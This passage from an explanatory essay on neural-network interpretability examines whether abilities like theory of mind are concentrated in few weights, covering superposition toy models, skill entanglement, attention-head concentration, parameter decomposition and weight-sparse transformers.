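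with *a* equal to 1 and every *b* equal to 0. The lead is 10, and it is a hundred times more sensitive to *a* than to any *b*. Fine-tuning then raises each *b* by 0.02 and leaves *a* alone, which adds 2 to the lead. An experimenter who sets *a* to zero destroys the answer, although *a* has nothing to do with the improvement. An experimenter who copies the *b* values into the original model transfers the whole improvement, although removing any one of them would make no visible difference.

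In a real model, the sensitive weights do change during fine-tuning, but together with the others. Copying a tenth of them without the rest causes large disturbances in the recipient that its other weights have not adjusted to. The insensitive weights are safer to copy because the model tolerates errors in them. Yang and colleagues could therefore have found this contrast even if the useful changes were spread evenly over all the weights.

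The two kinds of experiment sometimes agree. Christ and colleagues found that enlarging the weights necessary for mathematics slightly improved the model's performance on it. But damaging weights isn't enough to identify which ones to copy, just as the attention heads necessary for mathematics are not sufficient for it.

For theory of mind, an experimenter could fine-tune a weak model on false-belief stories until it did well, find the smallest graft that preserves the improvement, and test that graft on new plots and on false-photograph stories, which would show whether the added skill was specific to beliefs. Whatever the result, the graft would contain only what the weak model was missing, not any belief reasoning the model had already learned in pretraining.

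## Why training would concentrate an ability or spread it out

Ordinary training rewards a model for better predictions, regardless of where the weights behind an ability such as theory of mind are located. Whether those weights are concentrated in a few components or spread across many is a side effect of how networks learn. There are theoretical reasons to expect either outcome, and researchers have tested some of them on networks small enough to understand completely.

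### More features than neurons

A language model probably has to represent many more features (properties of the text, such as being in French) than it has neurons. It could do this by superposition, which means storing each feature as a direction across several neurons and letting the directions overlap. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use a toy network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study this. In its smallest version, the network has to pass five features through two hidden units and then recover them:

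*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *x* lists the strengths of the five features, *W* is a table of weights with two rows and five columns, *b* is a constant shift, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. In training, the five directions often settle into a regular pentagon. If each has a length of 1, they could be:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
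|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

When only A is present, the two units hold (1, 0). The network multiplies these values by each feature's direction, which gives 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A shift of −0.31 followed by the ReLU removes everything except A, which comes out at 0.69. (Directions about 1.2 long, with a larger shift to match, would bring it up to 1.)

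The scheme can fail when two features are present together. If A and C are both present, the units hold (0.19, 0.59), and the network computes 0.19 for A, 0.19 for C and 0.62 for B. The shift then removes A and C, and the network outputs B, which wasn't present. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

The first unit in this network carries part of all five features, but removing it can give a misleading result. Without it, the reading for A drops from 1 to 0, while the reading for B drops only to 0.90. An experimenter who tested only these two features would conclude that the unit is specialised for A. The readings for C and D would also drop, to 0.35, and the shift would remove almost all of what remained.

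### Skills that share neurons

Abilities may also end up sharing neurons because nothing in training prevents it. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), small networks learned six simple skills and two compound ones. Each simple skill was to detect whether three particular input bits included an odd number of ones, and each used a separate set of bits. Control bits indicated which skill to use. When three control bits were on, the network had to detect whether all nine corresponding bits together included an odd number of ones, which is a compound skill. The two compound skills used different bits, so a network could have used separate neurons for each.

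In one experiment, researchers tried to keep one compound skill and delete another. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the first skill, then briefly retrained the network on that skill alone. The retraining was too short to learn a compound skill from nothing, so any recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived. Even after removing as many neurons as the first skill could spare, they could often still recover some of the second. In some networks, however, the skills were separate enough that the removal deleted the second one. The amount of entanglement depended heavily on the random seed, so the same task and training method can produce either entangled or separable skills.

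Michaud and colleagues also tried to separate the two skills. They trained a network further on the first compound skill while penalising the size of each neuron's weights, which pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero. Afterwards, they could not recover the second skill however many neurons they removed. But this training included only the first skill, so it may have erased the second rather than moved it to other neurons.

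Sharing parts between skills can help a network learn. Of 40 networks trained on four simple skills and a compound of all four, 27 learned the compound, but none of the 40 did when trained on the compound alone, even with 2 billion examples. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network computes the simple answers in one layer and combines them in the next. If reasoning about beliefs is also built from simpler abilities, such as keeping track of where objects are, many of the parts it needs will serve other tasks too.

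The researchers also tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B to a smaller model that only predicts Python code. After some retraining on Python, removing the parts that seemed least important for Python worked about as well as removing random parts. This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons, but the importance scores were only moderately accurate, and retraining can hide differences between selected and random parts because the model may rebuild what it lost. Christ and colleagues, who did not retrain, found a large difference between selected and random weights for mathematics in a version of the same model.

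### Interference as a reason to separate

Overlap can also cause problems, as when A and C appeared together in the pentagon network. Han and colleagues suggest in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that these problems could explain why tasks from different domains share fewer neurons. In their example, predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require deduction to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning to find a motive and physical reasoning to work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons represent all of this at once, the information may get mixed up.

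Interference can also occur during learning, when a training step that improves one ability worsens another that uses the same weights. Separate neurons would avoid both problems. In brains, separate regions might also save energy, because fewer neurons have to be active for any one task. Training a language model doesn't penalise active neurons, so energy can't explain any separation found in language models. Han and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which image networks trained on both faces and objects divided into two distinct parts without being designed to.

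This argument gives less reason to expect separate neurons for beliefs than for, say, grammar and arithmetic. If two tasks need the same computation, a training step that improves one will tend to improve the other. Stories about outdated photographs could help a model learn to handle outdated beliefs, and training would not need to separate the two to avoid interference. This is consistent with Sahin and colleagues' finding that many of the same attention heads are used for both kinds of story.

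A model can also avoid interference without using separate neurons. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles, so a model can read one without picking up the other, even though each uses both units. This may be enough in the residual stream. Separate neurons are more useful inside a feed-forward layer, where a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and so mixes any features that share it. Interference is therefore a reason to expect a model to keep information separable, but not necessarily to store an ability in a few weights.

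### A proof that features settle in single heads

Nguyen and colleagues found that removing a few attention heads can improve a model's performance on a task. To find out why, they studied a much simpler model and proved that, in it, gradient descent can put a feature that two tasks need to treat differently almost entirely into one head.

The two toy tasks use three variables, *U*, *V* and *W*, each randomly 1 or −1. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* are positive.

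| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | *U*, *V*, 0 | *bV* |
| B | *U*, 0, *W* | *aU* + *cW* |

The conflict is over *U*, which the model should ignore in task A but multiply by *a* in task B. The model has three attention heads, and its answer is the sum of their outputs. Head *h* multiplies feature *j* by

*c_hj* = *o_hj* *v_hj* tanh(*q_hj* *k_hj*)

where *q*, *k*, *v* and *o* are single weights from the head's query, key, value and output matrices. For small numbers, tanh(*x*) is almost equal to *x*, so early in training each multiplier is roughly the product of four small weights.

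The model has to use the same multiplier for *U* in both tasks, so its overall error is lowest when that multiplier is *a*/2. If *a* is 2, the multiplier is 1, and the average squared error is 1 on each task. This determines only the heads' combined multiplier. Each head could supply a third of it, or one head could supply it all.

The theorem shows that gradient descent from small random weights ends with one head supplying almost all of the multiplier. To see why, suppose the four weights for *U* all start at 0.02 in one head and at 0.01 in another. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other three, so the weights in the first head initially grow eight times as fast (0.02³ is eight times 0.01³). By the time the first head supplies nearly the whole multiplier, the weights in the other have grown only to about 0.0115. They stay small because the error that drove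 their growth is gone.

The same thing happens to *V* and *W*, and chance determines which head ends up with each feature. The probability that the head with *U* has neither of the others is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In that case, if *a* = 2, removing this head lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. Removing a head can therefore improve performance on one task even when training has found the best compromise between the two.

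The proof assumes that all the weight matrices are diagonal, meaning that every entry off the main diagonal is zero, so a head can't mix one feature with another. It also assumes that the features are given, whereas a language model has to learn its own. Finally, it assumes that the starting weights are small enough and that every training step uses the exact average error over all possible inputs. Nguyen and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains the improvements they found in language models.

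The theorem also doesn't support the interference argument. *V* and *W* each end up in one head even though they involve no conflict, because the concentration comes from multiplying small weights together. In the other 5/9 of cases, *U* shares a head with at least one of the useful features, so conflict doesn't keep them apart either. An ability may also need many features. If the result held for a layer with 32 heads, an ability that needed ten features would be spread over about nine heads on average.

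### Looking for parts that aren't neurons

If a model stores abilities as overlapping directions, an ability could depend on a simple mechanism but look widespread to anyone counting neurons or heads. Parameter decomposition is meant to find such mechanisms. It treats a model's weights as one long list of numbers and splits that list into several lists, called components, that add up to the original. A weight of 0.5 might be the sum of 0.3 from one component and 0.2 from another, whereas a mask has to include or exclude the whole weight. In the pentagon network, the natural components are the five columns of *W*, one for each feature. Standard ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, would find at most two parts because *W* has only two rows.

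Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which trains a set of components to meet three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights. On each input, the few components with the largest estimated effects must reproduce the model's output by themselves. Each component must also be simple, involving as few directions and layers as possible. One drawback is that the researcher has to choose in advance how many components to use per input. The method also needs a lot of memory, because every component is as large as the whole model.

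Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoided both problems. They split each weight matrix into rank-one parts (one column times one row). Small networks learn to predict how necessary each part *c* is on a given input *x*, as a number *g_c*(*x*) between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by a random number between *g_c*(*x*) and 1. A part with a score of 1 always stays as it is, while a part with a score of 0 may be left alone, weakened or removed almost completely. Training minimises

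*L* = *L*_sum + *β*₁*L*_output + *β*₂*L*_layer + *β*₃ Σ |*g_c*(*x*)|^*p*

*L*_sum is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. *L*_output measures how much the model's output changes when the random numbers are applied to every matrix, and *L*_layer does the same for one matrix at a time. The last term penalises high scores to minimise the number of parts treated as necessary. The researcher chooses *p* and the three values of *β*.

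The random numbers also help rule out decompositions that reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without describing how it works. As Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a decomposition could contain a separate component for every training example and use only that component when the example appears. Leaving random amounts of the supposedly unused components switched on would spoil such a decomposition's outputs.

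Both methods recovered the right components, with almost exactly the right directions, in the pentagon network and in a larger one with 40 features and ten units. The attribution-based components were 7% to 11% too small, while the stochastic ones were within about 1% of the right size.

A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so many neurons have to contribute to several functions. The stochastic method split the matrix leading into these neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. Each part involved several neurons, so removing neurons could not have separated the functions.

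The attribution-based method split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 components, roughly one per function, but the stochastic method found that the whole matrix acts as a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was wrong because of a badly chosen number of components per input. A decomposition can therefore find a separate part for each function where the network has none. This is a bigger problem in a language model, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

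### From toy networks to language models

The 2026 study was the first to apply parameter decomposition to a whole language model, except for the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. The model was small, with four blocks and 67 million parameters. The researchers also made the test stricter. Besides weakening the supposedly unnecessary parts at random, they searched for the combination of weakened parts that would do the most damage.

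The model used about 10,000 parts, with an average of 205 of them, or 2.1%, at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts with a score above zero at each token, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The retained parts therefore explain much of what the model does, but they miss a good deal. With a long enough search, the researchers could also change the output drastically by weakening only parts that were supposedly unnecessary, so some of those parts must matter in combination.

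The 205 parts also change from token to token, so any one ability may still depend on many parts overall.

The results for attention are more relevant to studies that remove heads. In the attention layer that the researchers examined most closely, no query or key part was confined to one head. One query part and one key part together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Subtracting the pair's contribution removed this attention in all the heads that had shown it clearly. Someone removing heads one at a time would probably conclude that this behaviour is spread out, when much of it depends on two rank-one parts. But both parts are active on more than 96% of tokens, so the mechanism, though simple, is not specialised for a particular task.

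The method is hard to scale up. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed a single weight matrix in each of three larger models, including Qwen-3-8B. They trained the parts to reproduce the output of that matrix rather than of the whole model, and linked each part to a feature in the model's activations. To test whether the parts were interpretable, they gave a language model four examples that activated one part and one example from another part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, the language model picked correctly 62% of the time with their parts and 20%, no better than guessing, with parts from Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method.

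Cao and colleagues' parts are easier to interpret, but there is less evidence that they are the mechanisms the model actually uses, because the method doesn't require that unused parts can be removed in any combination. Neither study comes close to decomposing belief reasoning. The 67-million-parameter model is almost certainly too small to have much of it, and the larger models were decomposed only one matrix at a time.

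### Models built to be separable

Researchers can also change training so that abilities have to use fewer parts of the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

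They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. The sparse models' circuits were also both sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

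The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's information to the end of the string. Even these components are not completely isolated, because they have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that single weights in such models also appear interpretable.

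This separation makes the models less capable. If two models have the same total number of weights, counting zeros, the sparser one has smaller circuits but predicts code less well. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. They describe the models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models.

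Dividing a model into a few large modules is a much looser constraint. Some language models are mixtures of experts, in which each token goes through only some of the parallel subnetworks. The Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, which AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, gives the experts specialities modelled on those of brain networks. According to Han and colleagues, this specialisation preserved performance on reasoning and made the model easier to interpret and steer. If so, separating broad kinds of reasoning may barely reduce performance, although each expert is still far larger than the tiny sets of weights in the theory of mind claim.

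In both designs the researchers imposed the separation, so neither shows that ordinary training makes abilities compact. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, dense models trained on the same kind of data needed larger circuits for the same tasks, so ordinary training did not produce the compact solution even though one was possible. The factor of 16 probably exaggerates the difference, because Gao and colleagues measure a circuit by its connections. Ten neurons that read from ten coordinates have 100 connections in a dense model but might have only ten in a sparse one.

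A sparse model can help explain what a dense one does. In a sparse model, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, so they may use the same method, spread over more components.

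A sparse model that passed false-belief tests would give an idea of how few parts the task needs. Researchers would still need to experiment on an ordinary model to find out how many parts it uses.
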